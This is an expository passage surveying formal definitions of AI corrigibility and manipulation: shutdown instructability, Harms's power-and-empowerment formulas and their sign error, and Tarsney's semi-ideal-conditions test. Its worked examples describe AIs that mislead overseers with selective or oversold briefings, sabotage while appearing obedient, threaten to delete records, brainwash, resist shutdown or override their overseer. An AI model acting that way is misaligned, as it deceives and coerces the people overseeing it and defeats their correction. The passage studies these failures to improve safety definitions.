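Even then, the theorem guarantees only the weaker form of obedience, which covers orders that the overseer actually gives.

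### Later work on the definition

*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes shutdown instructability as stronger and more nuanced than its own notion of not resisting shutdown. Under the paper's notion, an AI counts as safe if it eventually reaches a shutdown state, even if it delays shutdown by inappropriately influencing the people who decide.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* builds on the definition more directly. It criticises the need for an explicit human utility function, which it says limits practical use. It gives the AI these objectives, in order of priority: deferring to the overseer, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. The paper proves that such an AI is corrigible in a single round of the partially observable off-switch game. It then uses Carey and Everitt's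 theorem to prove that the AI is beneficial.

That second proof assumes that the overseer is vigilant. In the original definition, the AI had to make the overseer vigilant. *Core Safety Values* instead gives the AI a narrower duty to be truthful, scoring it +1 if every sentence it says is true and −1 otherwise. An AI that says nothing gets +1, and so does one that chooses a lenient test and reports the result accurately. The objective therefore penalizes overselling that relies on lies, but not silence or the selective briefing.

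The same paper extends the analysis to many rounds, with a variable for how much control the overseer has lost. A corrigible AI may not make a move expected to increase this loss by more than doing nothing would. This addresses gradual loss of control, which a single round can't represent. However, the guarantee of benefit is much weaker than in the single-round case, because it applies only if the task's lowest expected value in any round, when the AI breaks no safety rule, is at least the largest value a single round can have, so every round must be worth the maximum.

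*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) treats shutdown separately from manipulation, leaving non-deception outside its scope. It argues that the case for expecting catastrophic resistance to shutdown needs substantial further assumptions and evidence. Thorstad's version of the problem requires an agent to shut down on request, refrain from trying to prevent requests, and otherwise pursue its goals competently. It drops Elliott Thornley's earlier requirement that an agent not try to *cause* a shutdown request, because encouraging one may be desirable when the agent's actions would lead to catastrophe. Carey and Everitt go further, since an AI that ensures vigilance must make sure that the overseer requests a shutdown whenever the overseer's own information calls for one.

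## Comparing the overseer's values with what they would be had the AI done nothing

A shutdown-instructable AI may still change what its overseer wants, as long as the overseer asks for a shutdown when one is needed. In 2024 Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a measure that counts such changes against the AI. The measure is part of the Corrigibility as Singular Target (CAST) research agenda, which would make corrigibility an AI's only goal.

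Harms calls an agent corrigible if it robustly acts to empower its overseer to freely fix flaws in the agent, including flaws in its actions and their consequences. The word "freely" excludes an AI that secretly controls the overseer. He formalizes the idea by defining power, then using it to define empowerment, manipulation and corrigibility. He warned from the start that the formulas were wrong and incomplete, and in 2025 he described in print a flaw serious enough that he abandoned them.

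### Power as values acting through decisions

In Harms's account, a person has power over some part of the world if it turns out as they want because of what they do. His model has four variables:

- The environment, x, contains everything that shapes the person's values, such as genes or brainwashing. It also contains the AI.
- The values, v, give each outcome a score.
- The action, a, is what the person deliberately does, such as giving an order.
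- The outcome, d, is the state of whatever part of the world is in question, such as what the person has for dinner.

Values affect outcomes through actions, but they can also do so by other routes, for instance if the person's body language reveals what they want. Harms's formula is meant to give credit only for the route through actions:

localPower(x, v) = E[v(d)] − E[v(d′)].

Both terms use a second set of values, v′, drawn at random from a fixed distribution Q. In the first term, the person acts on their own values, v, while everything else responds as though their values were v′, so a ∼ P(A | x, v) and d ∼ P(D | x, v′, a). In the second term, the person acts on v′ and everything else still responds to v′, so a′ ∼ P(A | x, v′) and d′ ∼ P(D | x, v′, a′). Both terms score the outcome using v. The difference between them is how much the person gains by acting on their own values instead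 of random ones.

Power(x) is the average of local power over values drawn from Q. Q gives more weight to simple values and does not depend on what this particular person is likely to want. If it did, the AI could change the score by changing the person. Making someone's values completely predictable would then bring their measured power to 0, because v′ would always equal v. Making their values more random would usually raise it.

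### Queen Alice's dinner

In Harms's example, servants bring dinner to a queen called Alice. She values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders her favourite 90% of the time and each of the other dishes 5% of the time. Under Q, every dish is equally likely to be the favourite.

Suppose the servants bring what she ordered 70% of the time and each of the other two dishes 15% of the time. Alice then gets pizza 64.5% of the time and each of the others 17.75% of the time, for an average value of 44.5 to her. If she ordered according to random values, each dish would be equally likely to arrive, and the average would be (80 + 10 − 50)/3 = 13.3. Her local power is the difference, about 31.

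| Servants | First term | Second term | Alice's power | Value of the dinners she gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incompetent | 44.5 | 13.3 | 31.2 | 44.5 |
| Obedient | 70 | 13.3 | 56.7 | 70 |
| Read her body language and ignore her orders | 13.3 | 13.3 | 0 | 80 |

The third group of servants always brings Alice her favourite dish, whatever she orders, so she eats best when she has no power. In the first term, these servants respond to the random values v′ regardless of her order, so ordering according to her own values gains her nothing.

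The measure therefore distinguishes deferring to someone from giving them what they want. An AI playing an assistance game may stop asking once it can predict the answer, but under Harms's measure a correct prediction does not count unless the overseer's decision determines the outcome. In 2024, before he found the flaw, Harms applied the measure to the shutdown problem. He concluded that even if the AI is almost certain that the overseer wants it off, it does not switch itself off at the first step, because it could not then carry out any other order. It helps the overseer express what they want, waits, and shuts down when told to.

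The same calculation gives mixed results for Carey and Everitt's chatbot, if Q makes users equally likely to benefit from the conversation or be harmed by it. Users have a power of 0.5 when the chatbot respects and obeys them, and −0.5 when it manipulates them into asking for the wrong thing and then obeys. But they also have a power of 0.5 when the chatbot manipulates them and then inverts their requests, because each request still controls the outcome even though manipulation has reversed its meaning.

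### From power to corrigibility

Empowerment compares the person's expected power under the AI's policy, π, with their expected power under the null policy, π₀, in which the AI does nothing:

empowerment(π) = E[power | π] − E[power | π₀].

An AI that maximised only a person's empowerment would brainwash them if doing so increased their power. The measure of power ignores what the person's values are, so the AI could replace them entirely. A related problem arises in work on other measures of power. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes that an AI maximise people's ability to attain a wide variety of goals, added up across people and time. It lists strategic manipulation of human beliefs and refusing to be paused among the possible side effects, as does *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026). Both papers leave open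 whether these effects are undesirable, since they would occur only when they increased total human power.

Harms instead multiplies empowerment by a second factor:

corrigibility(π) = empowerment(π) × sim(P(V | π), P(V | π₀)).

P(V | π) is the probability of the person having each possible set of values under the AI's policy, and P(V | π₀) is the same under the null policy. The function sim measures how similar the two distributions are, from 1 if they are identical to 0 if they do not overlap. Harms chose a product over a sum because he saw no obvious way to decide how much empowerment should offset a given change in values. He also gives a separate measure of manipulation:

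manipulation(π) = (1 + max(0, −empowerment(π))) / sim(P(V | π), P(V | π₀)) − 1.

This is 0 if the AI neither disempowers the person nor changes their values, and it rises if the AI does either.

Applying these formulas to the briefing example requires choosing Q. Suppose Q gives equal weight to the overseer's actual values and to the exact opposite values, which assign +10 to continuing a bad project and −10 to continuing a good one. The overseer's power is then the average of what an overseer with each set of values would get, judged by those values.

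| Briefing | Overseer with actual values | Overseer with opposite values | Power | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Full | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Selective | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Overselling | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

None of the briefings changes the overseer's values, so the similarity is 1 and corrigibility equals empowerment. The AI gives the full briefing. This improves on shutdown instructability, which also permitted silence and the selective briefing. The full briefing ranks highest because accurate information makes the outcome depend more closely on what the overseer wants. That reason applies more generally, although the exact figures depend on Q.

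### What the similarity term cannot distinguish

Suppose that, if the AI did nothing, a person would have a 70% chance of caring most about family and a 30% chance of caring most about work. After a conversation with the AI, the chances are 50% each. Harms suggests measuring similarity as exp(−D), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here

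D = 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.7) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.3) ≈ 0.087,

so the similarity is about 0.92. The formula gives that figure whether the conversation was a philosophy lesson that the person was glad to have or a session of brainwashing. It uses only the two distributions, and nothing about how the person got from one to the other.

The penalty is too high for teaching philosophy, yet it is not high enough to deter brainwashing. An AI loses about 8% of its score by teaching philosophy, so it has a reason to avoid the subject. But it will brainwash the person if doing so increases their empowerment by more than about 9%, since 1/0.92 ≈ 1.09. Even making the person almost certain to put family first would only reduce the similarity to about 0.7.

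Harms acknowledges that the term discourages an AI from helping people develop their values in ways they would endorse. He adds that it could lead the AI to brainwash people into *unlearning* anything its earlier actions had taught them, because that would bring their values back towards the baseline. He knew of no better formula, and Steven Byrnes doubts that a precise one exists. Some other accounts replace the null policy with what the person would endorse after informed reflection.

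The similarity term also compares only values, so it does not measure influence on beliefs. Designers could apply the same comparison to decisions, but the null policy is a poor baseline there too. In the briefing example, the overseer never continues a project after silence, so the full briefing counts as influence and its similarity to silence is 0. The selective and overselling briefings also have a similarity of 0, so all four briefings have a corrigibility of 0 and the AI has no reason to prefer the full one.

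The comparison can favour concealment. Suppose each project is good with probability 0.6, and an uninformed overseer continues every project except for a 1% chance of stopping it by mistake. A full briefing reduces the share that continue to 60%, which gives a similarity of 0.31. A briefing that hides half of the bad projects leaves the share at 80%, which gives a similarity of 0.65. With the same Q as before, the full briefing gives twice as much empowerment (about 4 against 2), but after multiplying by similarity it scores 1.2 and the concealing briefing scores 1.3. The concealing briefing scores higher because it keeps the overseer's decisions closer to those they would have made uninformed.

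### Influence from other people, and change over time

Wei Dai, another writer on AI alignment, objected that the null-policy baseline would stop an AI from protecting its overseer against manipulation by others. If a propagandist would have changed the overseer's values had the AI done nothing, those changed values are the baseline, and the AI loses points for preventing the change. Wei Dai thought this might happen even if the overseer had asked for protection.

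Harms agreed and thought the AI could not even let the overseer use its general-purpose tools, such as a fortress it had built, for self-defence. In the extreme case, it might manipulate the overseer on behalf of the people who would otherwise have done so.

A related problem appears over long periods. If the AI did nothing, the overseer would probably switch it off and build a replacement. If that replacement would then change the overseer's values, the real AI would score best by making the same changes itself.

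Harms answers both objections by limiting the baseline to the present moment. He imagines an AI that acts normally but has a 1 in 10³⁰ chance each minute of freezing for that minute. The baseline is then what the overseer would value if the AI froze now, which is roughly what they already value. An AI with this baseline could build the fortress on request. Over the years the overseer's values might drift far from what they would have been without the AI, but they would differ very little from the baseline in any given minute.

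The same feature hides slow manipulation. If an AI moves someone from 70/30 to 50/50 in twenty steps of one percentage point, the similarity at each step is above 0.999, because the baseline already includes the earlier steps. Harms suggests adding a penalty for manipulating past and future versions of the overseer, but does not work out what it would be.

He had other reasons to focus on the present. When he averaged corrigibility equally over all time steps, an early command kept its weight forever, whatever the overseer said later. An AI told to shut down might also keep running, because shutting down would deprive the overseer's future selves of a useful assistant. Predicting that those future selves wouldn't want an assistant would not change this, because Q ignores evidence about what people actually want.

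Seth Herd, who works on a similar proposal based on following instructions, suggested that the overseer's present wishes could settle how much influence is acceptable. If the overseer doesn't want to be manipulated later, a corrigible AI would respect that. Harms disagreed that corrigibility means doing what the overseer wants. He gave the example of wishing on Monday that he would want to exercise on Tuesday, while not trusting an AI to rearrange his brain. An AI that served Monday's wishes might manipulate him into wanting to exercise. Harms thinks a corrigible AI would follow his instructions and leave his motivation alone, even if his distrust was unjustified.

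Wei Dai also questioned the appeal of the whole approach. Corrigibility was supposed to let designers avoid understanding human values, yet Harms's version depends on not manipulating those values, which nobody knows how to define. Harms replied that designers would not need to understand human values in advance, but the AI would need at least a rough understanding to avoid disrupting them. He agreed that the lack of progress was disheartening.

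Harms preferred to train the AI on carefully chosen examples rather than have it optimise a formula. Wei Dai asked how anyone would choose examples of non-manipulation without a clear idea of what it was. Harms proposed starting with uncontroversial cases in a few familiar tasks, training the AI to be passive everywhere else, and gradually extending the permitted range.

### The sign error

The flaw that Harms published in 2025 concerns the second term in the definition of power, which the formula subtracts. He included this term so that someone whose actions made no difference would have a power of 0, but the AI can raise its score by making the term as low as possible.

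To isolate the problem, Harms assumes that people's actions reveal their values perfectly and that the AI controls the outcome completely. Let f(s, t) be the outcome the AI brings about when the person's underlying values appear to be s and their action expresses t. Power then becomes

E[v(f(v′, v)) − v(f(v′, v′))].

He had originally reasoned that the AI would do best by always serving the values expressed in the action. Serving them makes the first term large. In the second term the AI sees only v′, so it could not work against v in particular, and trying to do so seemed likely to damage the first term as well. The error becomes visible in four steps:

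1. In the first term, the underlying values and the action come from two independent draws, so they usually disagree.
2. In the second term, both are v′, so they always agree.
3. An AI that can detect a person's values separately from their actions can check whether the two agree. It can serve the action when they disagree and, when they agree, produce an outcome that is terrible by as many sets of values as possible.
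4. This keeps the first term high and makes the second term very low, so measured power rises.

The calculation rewards the AI for making things worse when people's actions agree with their values, and real people's actions usually do. An AI that maximised this measure would therefore obey in hypothetical cases and do as much harm as possible in nearly every real one. Harms says it would want to make itself incorrigible and ruin as much of the universe as it could.

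Queen Alice's dinner can show the size of the effect. Suppose she now always orders her favourite, and the servants can also serve poison, which everyone values at −100. Obedient servants bring what she orders. Saboteurs guess her favourite dish from her body language. They serve poison if she orders that dish and otherwise bring what she orders.

| Servants | First term | Second term | Measured power | What Alice actually gets |
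|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient | 80 | 13.3 | 66.7 | Pizza (80) |
| Saboteurs | 20 | −100 | 120 | Poison (−100) |

In the first term, the order and the body language match by chance a third of the time, so the saboteurs score ⅔ × 80 − ⅓ × 100 = 20. In the second term, they always match, and Alice always gets poison. If the saboteurs compared her values in more detail, chance matches would become rarer and their score would approach 180. The similarity term doesn't prevent this, because the saboteurs can poison Alice without changing what she likes.

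Harms noticed part of the problem in 2024, when he wrote that the subtracted term might reward an AI for taking worlds that suit one set of values and making them worse by the standards of others. He did not see then that the AI could do this while appearing obedient in the first term. Few people had checked the mathematics, and he found the error only when he worked through a toy problem at another researcher's request.

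The error could have had practical consequences. Before Harms disclosed it, *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) set out a research programme for building corrigible language models. Citing Harms's 2024 work, the paper proposed, among other methods, designing a formal measure of corrigibility and using it as a reward in reinforcement learning. Harms had warned in 2024 against putting his formulas at the centre of any training process for advanced AI.

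### Attempted repairs

The simplest fix drops the subtracted term and scores only E[v(d)], with the action drawn from v and the other responses based on v′. Obedient servants then score 80 and saboteurs 20. But the measure no longer gives 0 to someone whose actions make no difference. If the servants discovered a dish that everyone values at 90, they would score best by serving it every night and ignoring Alice's orders. Harms raises a similar concern that, when orders are unclear, an AI with this objective would do whatever most sets of values favour. If most of them favour the AI gaining power, it might do so until the overseer made their wishes clear.

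His other repair keeps the subtraction that caused the problem but draws a third set of values, v″. In the second term, the person acts on v′ while everything else responds to v″, so actions and underlying values match no more often than in the first term. The saboteurs' second term is then ⅔ × 13.3 − ⅓ × 100 = −24.4, and their score falls to 44.4, below the obedient servants' 66.7. Harms thought this version was more complicated and still didn't capture what power means.

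A further weakness of both repairs is that they score the AI on cases where a person's actions are unrelated to their underlying values. When there are many possible sets of values, the actions almost never exactly match the person's values in the calculation, though they almost always will in practice, so the score barely depends on what the AI does when they match. Harms makes the related point that, under the second repair, an AI chosen using a model in which it learns nothing from a person's values would have to act in a world where it does, and nobody could be sure what it would do there. He concludes that the formulas are best kept only as a cautionary tale.

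### What Harms still defends

Harms still thinks corrigibility is the best available target for developers who insist on building very powerful AI, mainly because mistakes may be easier to recover from. An AI that is slightly less corrigible than intended may still help its developers find and fix the fault, whereas one that is slightly wrong about human values may resist correction. He also thinks corrigibility is simpler than human values, and that combining it with other goals is dangerous because those goals give the AI reasons to resist correction.

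In Shapira's *AI Corrigibility Debate*, Harms calls corrigibility "probably the least stupid thing" to aim for and says it solves only part of the problem. He would prefer that nobody try to build superintelligence yet. According to an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in October 2025, he considers even the CAST approach extremely dangerous, and effectively nobody was working on corrigibility full-time.

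His opponent in the debate, Jeremy Gillen, agrees that corrigibility is a good target but doubts that developers could reach it by repeatedly finding and patching faults. Harms has partly accepted this criticism. He had described corrigibility as a basin of attraction, in which an almost corrigible AI would tend to become more so as its developers corrected it. He now thinks this image makes the process seem less fragile than it could be, because a small change to a neural network could greatly change its corrigibility, and a real improvement might require a new design. Developers could also remove the visible signs of a fault without fixing it. Harms expects that without a much better theory of how such systems work, developers would run out of faults they could detect long before the AI was reliably corrigible.

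## Comparing the decision with the one the person would endorse if informed

Harms's baseline is the values a person would have if the AI did nothing. Another possible baseline is the decision the person would approve of if they were well informed. The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, uses this baseline to define manipulation and deception by AI systems.

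His definitions cover statements, meaning linguistic output of any length. A statement is manipulative with respect to a choice if it tends to move a person's behaviour further from what they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions. It is deceptive about a question if it tends to do the same to their beliefs.

### Semi-ideal conditions

A person is in semi-ideal conditions with respect to a question or choice if

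1. they have in front of them all the available information that is relevant to it, and
2. they have had enough time to deliberate, given how difficult it is.

"Available" information is what humanity as a whole has access to, such as records on the public internet. The person has limited time and may still misread the records or reason badly about them. Tarsney keeps the conditions this modest so that researchers could put real people in these conditions, or close to them, and observe what they decide. He thinks a standard based on perfect conditions would invite paternalism, because nobody can know what a person would decide under them.

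The informed version of a person advises the actual person, and endorses a choice if they judge it rational or otherwise appropriate for someone in the actual person's circumstances. This is usually, but not always, what the informed version would choose for themselves. For example, an overseer who has not seen a briefing should ask for one, but a fully informed version of that overseer would have no reason to. Tarsney's paper originally asked what the informed person would do, and he changed it because of cases like this. The idea comes from "ideal advisor" theories in metaethics, which explain what someone ought to do by what an idealised version of them would advise or want them to do. Tarsney cites a 1995 paper by Michael Smith for the classic argument that advice is the better test.

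For beliefs, the definition compares probabilities. Suppose a person gives a claim a probability of 0.4 and would give it 0.6 under semi-ideal conditions. A statement that lowers their estimate is deceptive, and so is one that raises it to 0.9, because 0.9 is further from 0.6 than 0.4 is. For choices, Tarsney calls a statement manipulative if it tends to make the person choose something that, under semi-ideal conditions, they would consider worse than what they would have chosen if the speaker had not intervened.

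### What Tarsney wanted the definition to do

Tarsney wanted to cover statements that mislead without being false. One of his examples is a politician who says that some people may have to pay higher taxes, knowing that everyone will. In 2021, Owain Evans and colleagues proposed holding AI systems to a standard of truthfulness and letting users ask follow-up questions, such as whether a day's research would change their mind. An overseer given the selective briefing could then ask, "Would I still continue the project if I knew what you know?" A truthful AI would have to answer no for every bad project. Tarsney replies that people who receive advertisements and political messages often cannot ask questions, and that a capable AI might discourage the right question or find a misleading answer that is not false.

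He also wanted a definition that does not attribute beliefs or intentions to an AI, mainly because a system that can persuade its operators to connect it to other computers is dangerous whether or not it has either. Another reason is that researchers disagree about whether current systems have them. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) similarly argues that definitions based on trickery fit poorly when an AI manipulates people without anyone intending it, and that unintended manipulation may be a greater threat than deliberate misuse.

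The last requirement was to avoid paternalism. If manipulation meant leading people away from what is actually good for them, an AI could hide evidence about a vaccine's side effects to keep people confident that vaccines are safe, or exaggerate the short-term benefits of exercise, without counting as manipulative. In practice, the AI's developers or regulators would also have to decide what is good for people. Tarsney therefore uses the person's own informed judgement as the standard.

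### Applying the definition to the four briefings

The briefing example shows a problem with the word "available". If only the AI knows which projects are good, the public record contains only the odds, and an overseer who had studied it would stop every project. A full briefing would then count as manipulative whenever it led the overseer to continue a good project. To apply the definition to an AI that knows more than the public, we have to count what the AI knows as available.

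With that change, an informed overseer would continue the good projects and stop the bad ones. The table compares those choices with the overseer's choices after each briefing, and then compares each briefing with silence.

| Briefing | Choices that differ from the informed choice | Better choice than after silence | Worse choice than after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 40% (good projects stopped) | – | – |
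| Full | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| Selective | 40% (bad projects continued) | 40% | 40% |
| Overselling | 50% (bad projects continued) | 40% | 50% |

A favourable report on a bad project makes the overseer continue a project they would otherwise have stopped and would want to stop if informed. The report is therefore manipulative, even if the AI ran a lenient test and reported the result accurately. This criterion improves on shutdown instructability, which the selective briefing satisfied. The selective briefing is still manipulative when the overseer knows the AI's policy. Tarsney rejects the requirement that manipulation be covert, because people can recognise an advertisement as an attempt to manipulate them and still be affected by it.

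However, this result depends on judging each report separately. Averaged over all projects, the selective briefing improves on silence as often as it makes things worse. If the AI let only three fifths of the bad projects look good, it would make things worse in 36% of cases and better in 40%. An evaluator who looked only at the average would conclude that this AI tends to lead people towards informed choices, even though it would still collect nearly twice the reward it gets from a full briefing.

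Pressure can also fall outside the definition. Suppose the AI truthfully says that it will delete the organisation's records if the overseer stops a bad project, and that losing them would do 12 units of harm. Continuing the project would do only 10, so an informed overseer facing this threat would endorse continuing. The threat determines the overseer's decision, but that decision is still the one they would endorse if informed.

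### Whether silence should count

When the AI stays silent, 40% of the overseer's choices are wrong, the same share as with the selective briefing. Tarsney's definition of manipulation covers only statements, so silence cannot count as manipulative. Extending the definition to silence would not change that, because his test for choices compares what the person does with what they would have done without the speaker, and when the speaker is silent the two are the same.

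This omission is serious when the AI benefits from the overseer's ignorance, as it does when 60% of projects are good. Other definitions cover such cases. The 2021 definition of deception by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, which Tarsney discusses, includes withholding a signal.

The definition could instead measure how far the overseer's final choice is from the informed one, regardless of what they would have done without the AI. Silence would then fail the test, but so would a short, honest summary that prevented most but not all of the overseer's mistakes. Every AI would also be at fault for every poor choice it could have prevented. A narrower rule would apply this stricter measure only where the AI has a duty to inform someone, as it does when its job is to brief an overseer. Designers would have to specify that duty separately, because the idea of an informed choice does not determine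 who must inform whom.

### Testing the definition on people

Tarsney suggests evaluating an AI system by comparing three things:

- what people believe or choose to begin with,
- what they believe or choose after exposure to the system's output, and
- what they endorse in the best approximation to semi-ideal conditions that researchers can manage.

The researchers would repeat this for many people and a wide range of questions. Tarsney estimates that assessing even one model would take thousands of hours of human work, and companies and campaigns can cheaply produce new variants of a model. He concludes that other AI systems would have to do at least part of the assessment.

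If the same people go through all three stages, the AI's message may affect what they later endorse. If researchers use separate groups instead, they can see how the totals differ but not which individuals the AI misled. For example, a message that leads ten people into one mistake and ten others into the opposite one leaves the totals unchanged.

Experiments on persuasion usually measure only the first two stages. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. With no disclosure, support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100. The chatbot was therefore persuasive, but to tell whether it was manipulative in Tarsney's sense, the researchers would also have needed to know what participants would have thought after studying the issue.

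### Extreme transparency

Some laws, such as California's SB 1001, require labels telling people when they are dealing with AI. Tarsney's proposal, which he calls extreme transparency, would also require AI-generated content to identify the exact model that produced it and carry a record of the prompt and the full, unedited output. Readers could then see whether someone had told the AI to mislead them, or whether a campaign had quoted a trustworthy model selectively.

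Some evidence suggests that showing people a chatbot's instructions reduces its influence more than telling them it is an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed a second group a prominent notice that the chatbot was an AI, and the chatbot's effect on support was practically the same, at 13.1 points. The effect fell to 6.3 points in a third group, which also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its goal. The notice probably added little because at least 98% of participants in every group recognised that they were talking to an AI. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), an earlier experiment with 1,601 Americans, likewise found that labelling written messages had no significant effect on their persuasiveness.

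But a smaller effect is an improvement only if the chatbot was leading people away from views they would endorse. It was instructed to persuade with facts and evidence, so on some issues the disclosure may have kept people from moving towards a better-informed view. The disclosure also relied on the instructions being reported accurately, which a dishonest campaign might not do.

In the briefing example, disclosing the AI's policy helps only against overselling. The selective briefing works even on an overseer who knows the policy, because the disclosure does not tell them which favourable reports concern bad projects.

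### Defensive systems

Tarsney's other safeguard, the defensive system, is meant to supply the missing facts that the overseer needs. It is an AI that checks another AI's statements and adds context. Developers could train it by rewarding comments that bring people's beliefs and choices closer to those other people reached after sustained inquiry. This would be expensive, but Tarsney thinks developers might need to do it only once for each generation of AI systems. Governments could require such comments on all AI-generated content, companies could adopt them voluntarily, or charities could offer them as browser extensions. Tarsney would support a legal requirement only with very strong assurances that the training was politically neutral, for instance because the feedback came from a random sample of the population.

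Suppose a defensive system identifies half of the bad projects that the selective briefing makes look good. The overseer then continues all the good projects and continues a bad project in only 20% of all cases, so the overseer's value rises from 0 to 4 − 2 = 2. The system can do this only if it can access what the briefing AI found. Tarsney recommends giving defensive systems full information about the systems they monitor, while telling the monitored systems as little as possible about the defensive systems.

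Tarsney expects a defensive system to be able to counter a more capable AI, because leading someone towards the view they would reach on reflection is generally easier than leading them away from it, and because a liar has to keep every statement consistent with the others. The defensive system loses the second advantage against the selective briefing, which contains no lies. He also accepts that a hostile AI might need to succeed only once or twice.

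Two recent experiments tested simpler systems that warn users about manipulation as it happens. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective. An interface that pointed out the chatbot's tactics and hidden incentives reduced the shift in people's beliefs by 78%. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) tested four designs of a separate monitoring program on 150 people. Only one, which gave warnings at the moment of manipulation and did not require a written response, significantly reduced how often people followed the recommendations the AI was steering them towards, from 71.7% to 53.7%. Across the experiment, 80% of participants never flagged a manipulative message, so people may resist steering without being able to point it out. Such warnings can make people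 suspicious, which is useful when the AI's objective is harmful, but they do not show an overseer which projects are bad.

### Relevance, order and framing

To specify semi-ideal conditions, someone must decide which information is relevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) notes that selecting which information to present can steer people even when the information is accurate. Nutrition labels, for instance, may lead shoppers to think about health instead of taste. As with the stricter version of vigilance, there may be too many facts for anyone to read, and an AI that selects them partly controls the standard meant to expose its manipulation.

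The order and wording of the information can also affect the result. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90% of patients survive than if they hear that 10% die. A doctor who gives both figures still has to give one first. Tarsney does not assume that people in semi-ideal conditions reason well, so these effects can influence the choice he uses as the standard.

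Suppose 70% of informed overseers would endorse a project after reading its benefits first, but only 50% after reading its risks first. If an AI's briefing raises support from 55% to 65%, it moves support closer to the first figure but further from the second. Evaluators could test both orders and call a briefing manipulative only if it moves support away from both figures. The AI could then push support anywhere between 50% and 70% without breaking the rule.

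Some people defend deliberate framing by saying that every presentation has some frame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that some bumping is inevitable on a crowded train, but that this doesn't excuse a passenger who deliberately bumps a job rival out of the door. Similarly, an AI that picks an order of presentation because it gets more projects continued seems worse than one that picks at random. Tarsney's definition treats the two AIs alike if they produce the same choices, because it doesn't depend on the AI's reasons.

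### People who disagree or have no settled view

The same message can move some people closer to the choice they would make if informed and move others further from it. This problem does not arise in a private briefing, where there is only one overseer. A public message has many recipients, and Tarsney's phrase "tends to" does not specify how many of them the message may mislead. If the effects were averaged across recipients, a large benefit to a majority could obscure the manipulation of everyone else.

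A person may also have no stable informed view. Suppose an overseer with all the facts and plenty of time would continue a project on some days and stop it on others. Neither option is worse by the standard of what the informed overseer would choose, so no statement counts as manipulative, and the AI can steer the overseer to the option it prefers. Overseers may be easiest to sway on borderline decisions like this.

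The definition is also unclear when the AI changes what the overseer values. An overseer who has come to value bad projects would endorse continuing them under semi-ideal conditions, but would not have done so before the change. Tarsney does not say which version of the overseer sets the standard. Using a comparison group that never met the AI would favour the earlier values and, like the initial-reward approach, could hold people to values they have good reason to abandon.

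### Honest mistakes and good choices reached by bad means

In the draft paper *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, Thormann (2026) objects that Tarsney's definition of deception also covers honest mistakes. In one example, an AI has learned from internet forums that a seahorse emoji exists, so it tells a user this and links to a forum as evidence. The user ends up further from the belief they would hold if informed, so the statement counts as deceptive under Tarsney's definition, even though it matched the AI's internal representation of the facts.

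Thormann reserves the term "strategic deception" for cases where a system represents a claim as false and acts as it does because it is disposed to make someone believe the claim or to keep them from learning the truth. He defines such representations and dispositions by their role in guiding behaviour, so they do not require a mind. He thinks systems capable of strategic deception are more dangerous because they can adapt to each listener. He presents the concept as an addition to Tarsney's definition, which was not meant to identify strategic deception.

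The same distinction matters for manipulation. A briefing AI that mistakenly thinks a bad project is good misleads the overseer just as one that oversells the project does. The overseer makes a choice they would not endorse if informed in both cases, but the mistaken AI needs better information, while the one that oversells needs a different objective.

The opposite difficulty arises when an AI leads someone to the right choice by questionable means. For example, an AI might tailor a briefing to produce the right answer from an overseer who sometimes errs after a full briefing. If more time would correct those errors, the overseer's choice after the tailored briefing always matches the informed choice, so the briefing is not manipulative on Tarsney's account. Massimo Renzo would disagree, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's description of his view, because he thinks manipulation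 can consist of getting people to do what they have reason to do, but for the wrong reason. Akbulut and colleagues also define manipulation by its process.

In defence, Tarsney argues that focusing on process rules out too much, because people often accept a trustworthy source's word without deliberating, and intuition can lead them to wise choices. This is a reasonable reply if the aim is to protect people from being misled, but it is less convincing as an account of deference, which requires the decision to be the overseer's own.

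### Unlimited reflection

A more demanding baseline would be what the person would endorse if they knew everything relevant, reasoned without error and could reflect for as long as they liked. This would remove the effects of misreading and framing. Suppose an overseer would still misjudge one project in ten under semi-ideal conditions. An AI that talks the overseer out of one of those errors counts as manipulative under the semi-ideal standard, because that standard includes the errors, but would not under full idealisation.

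Unlimited reflection may not have a definite result, however. Suppose an overseer is unsure how much the disruption of moving staff to another city should count against a project. They might come to think that it matters more than anything the project could achieve if they begin by talking to the staff, but that it hardly matters if they begin by studying the project's benefits. Either view could survive any amount of further thought, because the overseer would interpret new arguments in light of it. Designers would therefore have to choose a starting point, and the overseer's present values might not determine which one. Semi-ideal conditions can also give conflicting results, but researchers can discover the conflict by running the test twice.

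An AI that defers to the idealised overseer may also override the actual one. Suppose it predicts that after unlimited reflection the overseer would want every project to continue. Overselling the projects then moves the actual overseer closer to the predicted choice, so this standard does not count overselling as manipulative. If the overseer studies the full facts for a month and still wants to stop 60% of the projects, the AI can attribute this to insufficient reflection. The overseer has no way to show that the prediction is wrong. An overconfident AI in an assistance game similarly treats the overseer's refusals as mistakes.

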